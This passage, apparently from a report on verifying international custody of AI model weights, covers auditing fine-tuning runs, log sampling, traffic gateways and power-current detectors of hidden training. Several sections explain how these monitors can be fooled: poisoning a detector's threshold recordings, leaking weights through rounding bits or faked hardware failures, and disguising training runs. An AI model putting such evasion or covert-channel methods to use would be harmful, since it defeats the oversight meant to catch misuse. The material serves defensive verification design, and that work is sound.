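Jin and colleagues tested AFTune on several open models, the largest of which was Qwen3-14B, with 14 billion weights. Fine-tuning it on 2,048 samples took 11 to 28 per cent longer with AFTune, depending on the size of the blocks. The saved data took up 179 to 304 gigabytes, and checking one block took 30 seconds to two minutes. Larger blocks reduced the extra training time and the storage but took longer to check. For comparison, running the entire job inside an enclave made a much smaller image model about thirty times slower. Newer enclaves that cover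 a whole rack have removed much of that slowdown, but AFTune can also check work done on chips without enclaves.

If the same percentages applied to the example run, it would take 18 to 21 hours instead of 16. Storage would be a bigger burden. With layers that pass on 16,384 numbers per token, the saved data would total about 1.9 petabytes, enough to fill nearly 70 large hard drives. The data would include 16 complete sets of intermediate weights, which the operator would have to treat as covered checkpoints until it could destroy them after the audit.

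How likely AFTune is to catch cheating depends on how many blocks the cheat has to alter and which blocks the customer checks. Jin and colleagues calculated these chances for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights:

| What the company does | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half of the steps | 5%, at random | 99.3% |
| Skips a quarter of the steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% |
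| Replaces 10% of the training data | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Replaces 10% of the training data | 10%, all where data enter the model | 97.8% |
| Alters 10% of the weights at one step | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

When weights are held in custody, the main worry is that an operator will swap the training data. It might commit to a dataset of insurance letters and then train on targeting manuals. The substitution would show in the bottom layers, where data enter the model, so inspectors could concentrate on replaying those. In the example run, they would replay 16 of the 400 blocks, or 4 per cent of the original computation, which would take a trusted server with eight H100s about 21 hours.

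The customer should choose which blocks to check only after the company has handed over every hash, because a company that sees checks under way can learn which blocks are safer to alter. When the researchers used AFTune to check a model's answers instead of its training, rounding errors in a common 16-bit format were large enough to hide deliberate changes, so they recommend at least 32-bit numbers for that purpose. The 16-bit format was adequate for checking training, because a successful attack had to change the weights far more than rounding did.

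AFTune depends entirely on the enclave's security, which is hard to trust if the host state can open the machine. An inspectorate would do better to replay blocks of the run on a server that both sides guard. The method also assumes a customer who ordered the run and knows it took place, but inspectors don't have that knowledge. If an operator fine-tunes the model on insurance letters as declared, then secretly fine-tunes it again on targeting manuals, every block of the declared run will pass and the audit will not detect the second run.

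### How many records to check

Replaying every answer would be expensive at a large service, so inspectors would have to take samples. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 3,200 checks, which have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator who misreports one record in a thousand. The total number of records hardly matters, so the same 3,200 checks would do for a small facility or an enormous one. They do much less well when false records are rarer:

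| Share of records that are false | Chance that 3,200 checks find one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 27% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% |

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single false record among a million, inspectors would need to check 950,000 of them. Random checks work well for catching an operator that cheats habitually, for example by serving a banned customer, but they offer very little protection against a state that needs only one forbidden fine-tuning run. If the operator leaves that run out of the log, sampling the records will not find it.

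Fine-tuning runs are much less common than answers. If an operator carries out 400 runs a year, auditing the input blocks of every run would take about 4 per cent of the computation the runs used. If inspectors instead chose 20 of the 400 at random, a single false entry would have a 95 per cent chance of going undetected. Inspectors should check every run and every copy, and sample only the answers and the remaining blocks within each run.

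### Finding events that nobody logged

Complete logging is hard even for a willing operator, and an operator with something to hide would create gaps on purpose. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published by the evaluation group METR, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents. OpenAI has since said it patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026).

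The most direct solution would be for the AI chips to keep the log themselves. Baker and colleagues describe how approved control software, loaded when a chip starts up, could make the chip record traces of everything it does. They think this approach could eventually leave less room for error than any other, but it requires chips that the host state cannot tamper with. Other methods monitor the chip from outside for traces of unlogged work.

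### Fingerprinting traffic at the gateway

The results of a computation are usually of little use until they leave the data centre. In June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues proposed a gateway that would record a hash of everything passing in or out. Inspectors would receive the hashes while the operator kept the data. If inspectors later selected a hash, the operator would have to supply the matching data and show, in a separate trusted facility, which declared computation had created it.

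An operator might secretly run the example model for a ministry and send the answers out through the gateway. Inspectors would already have the hashes of those answers. The operator couldn't match them to a log entry, so it would have to admit the undeclared work, refuse to explain or invent a false match. A replay would expose a false match, but only if inspectors chose that hash to check.

Neither side would have to trust the other's processor. Data travel through the gateway as light in optical fibres, and a glass splitter, which contains no electronics, can divert part of the light to a second reader. The operator would use one on the line to the inspectors to confirm that they receive only hashes. Each side could use further splitters to check that the other's equipment works correctly.

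Internet traffic also has room for hidden messages in places that no reader would look. A computer can choose certain addressing numbers freely, for instance, and could use them to spell out a secret. The gateway overwrites them with random numbers. If either side supplied the random numbers, it could use them to send messages of its own, so the two sides generate them jointly:

1. Each side picks a string of bits, say 1011 and 0110, and gives the other a hash of its choice.
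2. Both sides then reveal their strings, and the hashes prove that neither has changed its mind.
3. The gateway compares the strings bit by bit and writes 1 wherever they differ, which gives 1101.

Neither side can control the result, because each had to choose its string before seeing the other's. The gateway also holds data briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, since the timing of messages can carry information too.

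The operator has to store everything the hashes cover. For a data centre with 100,000 chips, the researchers estimate this at no more than 1,260 petabytes a year. Hard drives for that much data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre. A custody facility could need much less storage, because under the example cap of 170 kilobits per second, a year of outgoing traffic is less than 700 gigabytes and fits on one drive.

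The design works only if somebody watches the building closely enough to be sure that all traffic passes through the gateway and that there is no hidden radio or extra cable. The operator also has to keep its records for as long as the agreement requires. Finally, the replay facility has to reproduce the original answers accurately, because rounding differences would still leave room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token, by the researchers' estimate. In the worst case, where a thief controls every answer, this would be enough to smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a centre with 200,000 busy chips in under three days. The researchers expect this leak to shrink as AI software becomes more repeatable, and note that some systems already produce identical answers every time on the same hardware and settings.

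An operator could also send signals by faking hardware failures. The moment at which an answer breaks off can convey about 13 bits. With 96 failures a day, which is normal for a centre of that size, the operator could send roughly a thousand bits a day. That is too little to steal a model but enough to send four encryption keys or the coordinates of a few dozen targets.

The gateway does not limit what the operator can bring in. A billion tokens of training data take up about 2 gigabytes, and the operator could disguise them as ordinary questions. More seriously for custody, the gateway would not reveal a fine-tuning run whose results stayed inside the building. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest also tapping the cables between the AI chips, where the data exchanged during training would be visible.

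No one has yet tried the complete device. Its main components exist, and stock exchanges use similar equipment to record trades. The researchers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

### Checking the power supply

Fine-tuning uses electricity even if its results never leave the building, so inspectors could look for it in the chips' power supply. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested this in November on one Nvidia H200 chip. A probe around a supply cable recorded the current for 23.4 hours while the chip ran a small language model, trained it or sat idle.

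The detector learned only from examples of permitted work (reading questions, generating answers and idling), with no examples of training or of attempts to disguise it, and flagged anything that looked different. Kimpson tried five ways of disguising training, such as alternating it with answering in short bursts, running both at once, or varying the timing of each training step. The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training.

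For continuous monitoring, Kimpson set an alarm to go off when the detector flagged three of five successive windows. On the test day, the alarm detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary answers. The shortest episode lasted about five seconds, and the typical delay was three seconds. The alarm went off falsely once in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

If each of 256 chips produced false alarms at that rate, inspectors would face about 700 a day. The chip was idle for nearly all of the 8.8 hours. It produced no false alarms in the 29 minutes it spent generating answers, but so short a test can't rule out a rate as high as six an hour.

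The system is easiest to attack while inspectors are recording the permitted work. They use some recordings to teach the detector what is normal and others to set the threshold for how unusual a window must be to count as suspicious. In one experiment, Kimpson added 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the recordings that set this threshold. The detector then missed every window of the best-disguised training run and raised no extra alarms on permitted work.

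An honest omission can do similar damage. When Kimpson left idling out of both sets of recordings, the alarm sounded almost constantly while the chip was idle, so inspectors would soon notice the mistake. When idling was missing only from the recordings that taught the detector, the threshold rose so far that the alarm never sounded and the system missed all 188 episodes. Inspectors can guard against this by occasionally running training themselves to check that the alarm goes off. These tests need to include well-disguised training, because the detector that Kimpson sabotaged with 90 seconds of training still recognised undisguised training more than 99 per cent of the time.

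Other researchers have used labelled examples to teach detectors to recognise training. Kimpson reports that two such systems reached 97 and 98 per cent accuracy. One fell to 43 per cent and the other to between 48 and 88 per cent when the training was of LoRA add-ons and had been diluted to make it less obvious. An extra test brought the second system back to at least 98 per cent. Kimpson did not test this disguise, which is a serious omission for custody because a small add-on may be all a ministry needs.

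The experiment also differed greatly from a real facility. The test model had 168 million weights and ran on a single chip, while the example model has about 6,000 times as many weights. Nobody adjusted the disguises to defeat this detector, as a state with time to practise surely would.

If a custody facility permits some fine-tuning, inspectors would have to include it among the normal recordings the detector learns from, and the detector would then be likely to overlook a secret run of the same kind. In Kimpson's tests, the detector completely missed full fine-tuning once training made up 7 per cent of the recordings it had learned from. The best arrangement would probably be to reserve some racks for answering questions and monitor their current, and to confine fine-tuning to other racks, where inspectors would have to account for every chip-hour and replay parts of every run. Kimpson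 cites related work in which power measurements limited hidden computation much more tightly when inspectors could re-run the declared work.

An alarm shows only that a chip did something undeclared, which may have been a forgotten software test. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but does not by itself prove a violation. For ambiguous evidence in general, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and only later demand that the operator pause its chips.

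Monitoring the gateway and the power supply would not reveal an unlogged copy. A storage server can write the terabyte of weights to a drive in 17 minutes without using an AI chip or sending anything out of the building. To find such a copy, inspectors would have to rely on seals, cameras, searches at the door and a count of the drives.

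## How a host state could evade custody and what inspectors could detect

Seals, cameras and door searches work against a thief because the guards want to catch one. A host state can order the guards to ignore a theft, and it may have helped make both the building and the chips. It also makes the law, so it can forbid engineers to talk to foreigners, refuse an inspector's visa or declare large parts of the site a military secret.

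Unlike a thief, who risks prison, a state that breaks an agreement risks only what other states are willing to do about it.

A host state could evade custody in four broad ways:

| Evasion | What would show | How soon | What inspectors could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping back a copy before the declaration | Almost nothing until somebody uses the copy or talks | Years, or never | Interview staff and study old records |
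| Running a programme that it never declares | Chip purchases, and a large site if the programme trains models | Months for a large site, perhaps never for a small one | Trace chips and ask to visit suspect sites |
| Quietly subverting the declared site | Instruments that disagree, missing drives, staff who report it | Minutes to years | Inspect during construction and use their own instruments |
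| Seizing the site openly | Inspectors lose access | At once | Report the breach and withhold keys |

A company may cheat without its government's knowledge. To distinguish this from cheating that involves the government, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations. A government should normally notice a violation on its own territory before foreign inspectors do, so its failure to report one suggests it was involved.

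### A missing copy leaves no gap

When nuclear inspectors lose track of material, they can at least estimate roughly how much the state has to account for. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA's latest estimate of Iran's stockpile is 440.9 kilograms, dating from 13 June 2025. The IAEA can no longer establish the stockpile's size, composition or location.

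If a state left a copy of the weights out of the ledger, inspectors would have no shortfall to measure. They could visit every week for ten years without finding an error in the ledger.

The state needs AI chips to use the hidden copy of the weights. These chips draw power, give off heat and cost money, so inspectors might hope to find them instead of the copy.

### Looking for one server

The example model can run on eight chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, such as Nvidia's H200. Together they hold 1,128 gigabytes, enough for the weights and some working space. They fit in a single server that draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as nine American homes, so a ministry could run the server in an office basement.

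Satellites are very unlikely to find it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how well states could enforce AI agreements as the computation needed for a violation shrinks. They put reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. The server in the basement uses a thousandth of that:

10,000 kilowatts ÷ 10 kilowatts = 1,000

Cooling equipment is the main clue in a satellite image. A site with 10,000 H100s usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container, cooled by the kind of air conditioning that 43 per cent of American commercial buildings have. Electricity records are also less useful for smaller sites, because a steady load of 100 kilowatts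 is hard to pick out among millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single program that classifies satellite images. It recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is thin evidence and that intelligence agencies may do better. But even an agency that could find sites fifty times smaller would have a detection limit of 200 kilowatts, the power draw of twenty such servers. These estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide data centres. If a state conceals its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

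A secret programme becomes more visible when it does more than run a finished model. At 10 kilowatts for every eight chips, and with training at 40 per cent of the chips' rated speed, the figures are:

| Secret activity | AI chips | Power | Share of 10 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the example model | 8 | 10 kilowatts | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens in 16 hours | 256 | 320 kilowatts | 3% |
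| Training a similar model from scratch in 174 days | 10,000 | 12.5 megawatts | 125% |

If a state trains its own large model at one site, satellites have a fair chance of detecting the site, possibly while it is still under construction. The state could reduce that chance by spreading the work over several smaller sites, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres.

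### Chips with no known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping monitored sites from breaking the rules, keeping track of new chips, and finding hidden ones. They conclude that as the computation needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips is the first task to become impossible. The other two remain feasible for longer because they concern chips the authorities already know about, and because only a handful of companies can make advanced chips. If new chips were tracked perfectly, inspectors would have to search for hidden ones only once, at the start of the agreement.

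By then, however, there would be millions of chips to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's public database *AI Chip Owners*, which traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million include 1.12 million attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million that belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

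A million chips would fill 125,000 eight-chip servers. Many older chips have too little memory for eight of them to hold the example model, but a state needs only one suitable server. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for large sites.

The database also leaves smuggled chips out of its figures for China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025, with a central estimate of 660,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered, and Epoch AI allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent.

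Smaller purchases can sometimes be traced. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that works from public records, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, enough for seven eight-chip servers, for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Researchers could trace these purchases partly because Chinese government records mentioned them, and a defence ministry hiding a model would have good reason to keep its purchases out of such records.

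Tracking chips is still worthwhile because it makes an undeclared training programme much harder to supply and could gradually reduce the number of unaccounted-for chips. But it cannot give inspectors much confidence that a state has no spare server, and a spare server with a hidden copy of the weights is enough to evade custody.

### Subverting the declared site

Inspectors are more likely to detect evasion at the declared site, since they are already there. Their checks should start before it opens. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the plans of nuclear facilities and visits during construction to look for hidden rooms and pipes, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres. In a custody facility, inspectors would also have to account for every cable, since an extra fibre in a wall could carry the whole model out of the building.

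Once the site is running, the number of things to search becomes a problem. Under START I, an American-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors could stay at certain facilities around the clock. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that these inspectors searched every vehicle and container large enough to hold an item the treaty limited. They could ignore briefcases because a missile needs a large lorry or a railway wagon. Model weights can fit on a storage device small enough for a pocket, so inspectors guarding them would also have to search briefcases and pockets.

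How quickly a theft is detected depends on the state's method. If staff count the drives every day, they will notice a missing one within a day, but the count will not reveal a drive that somebody brought in, filled and took away. To detect that, inspectors need cameras, door searches and records of which storage machines were active, all under their own control. If these come from separate suppliers, the state has to defeat every one of them during the same seventeen minutes of copying. Each attempt needs technicians who know what they are doing and why, which Baker and colleagues see as one of the main benefits of layered checks.

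A patient host state would probably try to make monitoring failures look ordinary. One camera breaking during a storage repair may be an accident. Three such failures in a year would give inspectors reason for suspicion, but not proof. An agreement should therefore stop all work on stored weights whenever a required camera or seal fails. This would delay the operator by a few hours, but the host state could no longer use equipment failure as an excuse for unmonitored work.

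A state could also obey every rule inside the enclave and train another model on the enclosed model's answers. Cameras and seals would neither prevent nor reveal this.

### Open seizure and warning time

A host state that no longer cares about being detected could declare an emergency, send the inspectors home and take the drives.

States have already shut out nuclear inspectors. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia halted inspections under New START, the successor to START I, in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later. Iran has refused to let the IAEA return to the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that in November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant,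 its report says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Iran has declared a uranium-enrichment plant at Isfahan but has not let inspectors see it. An entry in a ledger of model weights would likewise be of little use if inspectors could not visit the site it named.

Nobody needs clever instruments to detect a locked gate. The difficulty is how little time is left to respond. A state that seizes uranium or plutonium still has to process it and make it into parts for a weapon. That usually takes weeks or months, and nuclear inspectors time their visits so that governments have a chance to act before the work is finished. The example model can cross a 10-gigabit link in 800 seconds. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection at twelve hours' notice, which is fast by the standards of arms control. In twelve hours, a state could make 54 copies of the model, one after another:

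12 × 3,600 ÷ 800 = 54

Governments may have longer to respond than this suggests, because a stolen model isn't immediately useful for every purpose. A ministry that wants to use the model to plan air strikes has to connect it to its own systems, test it and train officers to use it, which could easily take months. A hacking unit might use it the same day. The useful warning time therefore depends on what the state plans to do, which inspectors are unlikely to know.

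A breach of weight custody is also much harder to reverse than a seizure of uranium. Inspectors can weigh uranium that a state returns under a settlement, but if the state returns drives of model weights, nobody can show that it kept no copy.

If other states hold parts of the decryption key, stored backups stay unreadable even after the host state seizes the enclave and expels inspectors. The operator can also limit what the host could copy by keeping as few models as possible loaded in unencrypted form. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear agreements can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. If a custody agreement did the same, inspectors would not have to prove that the host copied anything after expelling them.

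### Would somebody talk?

Supporters of verification reasonably reply that a state must rely on people to keep its evasion secret. Employees can report a violation deliberately or reveal it accidentally in an interview. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors meet employees confidentially, in person and at regular intervals, so that a state cannot easily cut off a whistleblower.

The number of people involved matters a great deal. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Running a copy of a finished model takes far fewer. Suppose that each person who knows a secret has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. The chance of exposure is then:

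| Secret | People who know | In one year | In five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a hidden copy | 10 | 10% | 39% |
| Running and adapting it | 50 | 39% | 92% |
| Training a model with a team the size of GPT-4's | 287 | 94% | Almost 100% |

The 1 per cent figure and the numbers of people in the first two rows are only illustrative. A state would choose loyal people, pay them well and watch them closely. If that cut each person's yearly chance of revealing the secret to 0.1 per cent, ten people would have a 95 per cent chance of keeping it for five years. Baker and colleagues see the same weakness, and add that a state will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

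The history of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons gives some support to both sides. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, Iran secretly invested in its nuclear programme. The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group, exposed the effort in 2002, and IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had violated its obligations. Defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which had gone on for well over a decade despite employing tens of thousands of people. The Soviet programme faced no inspectors because the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection system. Baker and colleagues report that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies instead of discovering them itself.

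In these cases, the first warning came from outside the inspectorate. Inspectors were most useful afterwards, when they could visit a named site and establish the facts. A nuclear plant is still there when they arrive, and traces of nuclear material are difficult to remove completely. Inspectors looking for a server may find less, because a state can move it within hours, and an empty basement with a high-capacity power outlet doesn't prove much.

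Challenge inspections, which one member of an agreement demands because it suspects another, are more useful against a large training site than against a single server. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the suspected state may not refuse one. Nobody can clear a large training site in twelve hours, the convention's minimum notice, but a single server can be moved in that time, so an inspection helps only if the tip is precise and very recent. States may also be reluctant to demand these inspections. No member of the convention did so in its first twenty-five years.

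States would also disagree over the number of visits. War on the Rocks recalls the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, when Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Each side based its number on a political judgement about how much uncertainty it could accept, not on a technical calculation. The treaty they signed did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspection. Negotiators of a custody agreement may be tempted to leave out small military servers for the same reason.

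### What spies could add

Intelligence agencies can work without the host state's consent, which makes them especially useful against an undeclared programme. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that they first identify the people and organisations most likely to do forbidden work, then watch them through informants and intercepted communications. Financial records could show unusual hiring or chip rentals. The paper also suggests sting operations, in which agents pretend to recruit researchers for an illegal project. IFP recommends that American agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without other states' help.

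These methods work better against a programme that has to hire researchers and rent chips than against ten trusted officials with one server, who offer far fewer opportunities for detection. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's professional journal, argues that AI will flood technical intelligence with noise and disinformation, making human sources more important. It also warns that security services may use AI to predict where foreign officers will operate, which would make those sources harder to meet.

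An intelligence agency may refuse to reveal how it knows about a hidden server. Other governments may then reasonably doubt its claim, since American and British claims about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war were wrong. A custody agreement should therefore let states pass tips to the inspectorate but require inspectors to find their own evidence before they report a breach.

Rewards for informants can give a host state a pretext for restricting inspectors. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports that Iran has defended its restrictions on inspectors by citing security concerns and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information. A reward agreed on by all parties and paid by the inspectorate would give a host state less of a pretext than one from a rival's government.

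### Why custody could still be worth having

Even if inspectors used all these methods together, they would have little chance of finding one well-hidden copy on one server. There is still a good case for custody, based on what happens to later models.

Without custody, a ministry can ask a company for a copy, an engineer can send it the same morning, and everyone involved can talk about it freely because nobody has broken a rule. Under custody, the same transfer would have to be kept secret. Someone would have to get past the inspector at the storage room and explain the gap in the camera footage, and several officials would have to know why. If that raised the number of people in on the secret from 10 to 50, the chance of exposure within five years would rise from 39 to 92 per cent on the assumptions above. Custody would not make exposure more likely for copies that the state set aside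 before the inspectors came.

Custody also makes cheating easy to recognise once it is discovered. An undeclared drive whose hash matches an entry in the ledger leaves much less room for dispute than the question of whether a computation was military research or harmless science, which governments can argue about for years.

A clear breach does not guarantee a penalty. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) contrasts two cases. The IAEA's findings on Iran led to United Nations sanctions and then to the nuclear deal of 2015, though the United States withdrew from the deal three years later. When the chemical weapons inspectorate found Syria in violation in 2021, its members suspended some of Syria's privileges, but Russia blocked stronger measures in the Security Council. The United States and China can also veto Security Council action, so an agreement between them would need penalties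 that each could impose directly. Baker and colleagues list several, including sanctions, export controls and ceasing to comply in response to the other side's breach.

The greatest benefit of custody may come with time. If the parties keep developing models and train each new one under inspection from the start, a copy that a state hid on signing day falls further behind every year. To catch up, the state would have to steal a newer model from a site full of cameras and foreign inspectors, or train its own. Training its own would require thousands of chips and hundreds of staff, rather than the one server and ten trusted officials needed to hide a copy. Satellites, chip records and informants have a real chance of finding a programme that large.

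## What the logs reveal about military use and how to reveal less

A log detailed enough for inspectors to detect cheating can also reveal a great deal about permitted military work. A defence ministry that used the example model entirely within the rules would still leave a dated record of what its forces were working on, and officials from a rival state might be reading it.

How likely that is depends on the kind of agreement. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of nuclear verification that writers on AI often confuse. Under safeguards, an international agency checks that a state's civilian nuclear programme really is civilian, while in arms control, rival states check each other's weapons. Custody uses an international inspectorate, as safeguards do, but military models are closer to what arms control covers, and there rivals usually do the inspecting. *Who Watches?*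 (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) found that the strongest predictor of the type of inspection is whether an agreement has two parties or many. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues provides for both an international inspectorate, which has a duty to protect confidential information, and separate verification efforts by the United States and China.

### What each field gives away

The timing of log entries shows how busy a force is. A naval staff that normally fine-tunes its model every few months, but does so on four nights in one week, is probably preparing for something. Daily deployment entries are just as useful to a rival. Suppose a headquarters usually requests about 20,000 answers a day, and the daily count rose to 35,000 in the three days before each of its last two announced exercises. If the count reaches 35,000 again when no exercise has been announced, the rival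 gets a warning that it would previously have needed a spy to obtain.

The number of answers per day shows how much a force relies on the model. If a ministry goes from 2,000 answers a day to 200,000 within a year, its officers have presumably stopped doing that work by hand, and an attack on the site's power supply would disrupt the ministry far more. A rival can use the number of chips to estimate how much extra work the ministry could take on in a crisis. Inspectors need records of crashes to explain runs that take too long, but the same records show how reliable the equipment is.

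The names of datasets and tests are the most revealing fields in the logs. A dataset named "Strait sonar reports, January to June" reveals a region, a sensor and a period. A test named "Quiet diesel submarines, shallow water" reveals the target, and the submarines' operators can learn from a poor score that shallow water is a good place to hide.

Replacing a name with a hash helps only if the operator mixes in a new random number each time. Otherwise the same dataset always produces the same hash, and a rival can follow it from run to run as easily as by name. Such mistakes are easy to make. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026), which designs records for the actions of AI agents, describes an early filter that kept the identifier it was meant to remove.

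The ledger ties every copy of the model to a drive, and the building where the drive is kept shows which unit has the model. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to resist revealing where all their AI chips are if they see the chips as crucial to their power, since even in peacetime an attacker could use the locations to plan a cyber attack. They suggest hardware that reports its activity in detail but makes its location hard to determine. That could work for a rule about chips, but it is of little use in a custody facility because inspectors have to stand at the door.

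Routine fields also reveal useful information. A rival that has found a way to fool a parent model can try the same method on every descendant listed in the ledger. The approvers' names identify officers worth recruiting, and refused requests show what those officers wanted to do. Entry numbers reveal how many entries the operator makes. An inspector who sees entry L-2041 in March and L-2388 in April knows that the operator made 346 others in between. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians similarly estimated German tank production from serial numbers on captured tanks, and their estimates were much more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports.

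### Records in combination

Suppose the operator removes everything from the logs except the start times, which show fine-tuning runs on the nights of 4, 11 and 18 June. Commercial satellite images show a submarine leaving port two days after each run. When the next entry appears, a rival can guess that a submarine will sail two days later, even though no record mentions submarines.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) lists other information that a rival could combine with even a narrow compliance report, including power consumption, hiring, publications and supply-chain movements. A state cannot take back a log it has supplied, so it also has to allow for what a rival may infer from the log with future tools. A log that looks harmless in 2027 might reveal much more in 2032, when the rival could analyze it with a better model and five years of other evidence.

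### Why assurance and security conflict

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that a state will keep to an arms control agreement only if it has enough access to judge whether its rival is doing the same. But that access can expose the inspected state's weaknesses, which the inspecting state could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access is enough to reassure the inspecting state and still tolerable to the inspected one. For many weapons no such level exists, even when both states would prefer a deal to an arms race.

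As Daley summarises the argument, the conflict is worst when states cannot see enough from outside and inspectors have to enter sites that mix permitted and forbidden work. Missiles in fixed silos are a fairly easy case because they are large, stationary and distinctive. Biotechnology is a hard one because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Daley places large AI data centres between the two. A custody facility seems closer to the fermenter, because satellites cannot detect a fine-tuning run and the same 256 chips can process insurance letters in the morning and sonar reports at night.

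Harack and colleagues say the severity of the conflict depends on how sensitive the information is, how much of it has nothing to do with the agreement, and what the other side can find out anyway. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. An inspection does no harm to security if a rival's spies already know everything it would reveal. Harack and colleagues think workable compromises are likely for most of the AI agreements they examine.

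Daley is more worried, because he expects the problem to feed on itself:

1. A state fears that inspectors will learn too much, so it restricts what they may see.
2. The restrictions leave more doubt about whether the state is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more access, which gives the inspected state more to fear.

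AI speeds up the cycle because a program that is better at spotting forbidden training runs is also better at extracting secrets from routine reports. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can make agreement harder to reach.

This is a prediction, and Daley supports its parts with separate episodes from the history of arms control, not with a case in which the whole cycle occurred. It is still plausible, and custody may be more exposed to it than the agreement he considers, which would require the United States and China to declare very large training runs. Those runs would be few, while a custody log would record hundreds of small events a year, each giving readers of the log another chance to infer something about military use.

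Daley's main remedy is filterability, which means that inspectors learn whether a state has kept the rule and the state can check that they learn little else. A promise to ignore the rest is not enough. The treaty's technical body would have to specify what each monitoring method can reveal, test how much leaks when inspectors ask repeatedly or combine sources, limit how long it keeps data, and give the inspected state evidence of how it handled the data. Daley cites a study of minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks. He adds that the study does not establish filterability for a whole agreement facing a hostile state, and that it is a conjecture that monitoring of large computing sites can achieve filterability.

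### Showing less of the log

States could limit disclosure in several ways, which differ a good deal in how much assurance they cost:

| Method | What it hides | What a rival may still learn | Cost in assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes opened on challenge | Unopened entries | The entries it opens | Nobody checks the rest |
| Delayed release | Current operations | Past habits | Months of warning |
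| Aggregate reports | Individual runs | Trends and total use | Small violations vanish in the totals |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Data and weights | When and how much the ministry uses the model | Covers only rules that a program can test exactly |
| Automated review with a fixed verdict | The records reviewed | One verdict per question | Depends on the reviewer's accuracy |
| Separate AI sites | Bases and other military work | Activity at the AI site | Little, if all military use moves there |
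| Exemption for military use | Nearly everything | That the exemption is in use | All assurance about military use |

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* gives the fullest design for hash-only records. As with the traffic gateway, inspectors hold only hashes and later choose some at random. The operator opens the matching entries in a sealed computing environment at the monitored site. The environment releases only an answer, in a format both sides agreed on beforehand, and the confidential data never leave the site, even in encrypted form. A record may fail to match its hash because of a software fault, so the two sides need a procedure that reveals more in stages until they can tell whether the mismatch was accidental or malicious.

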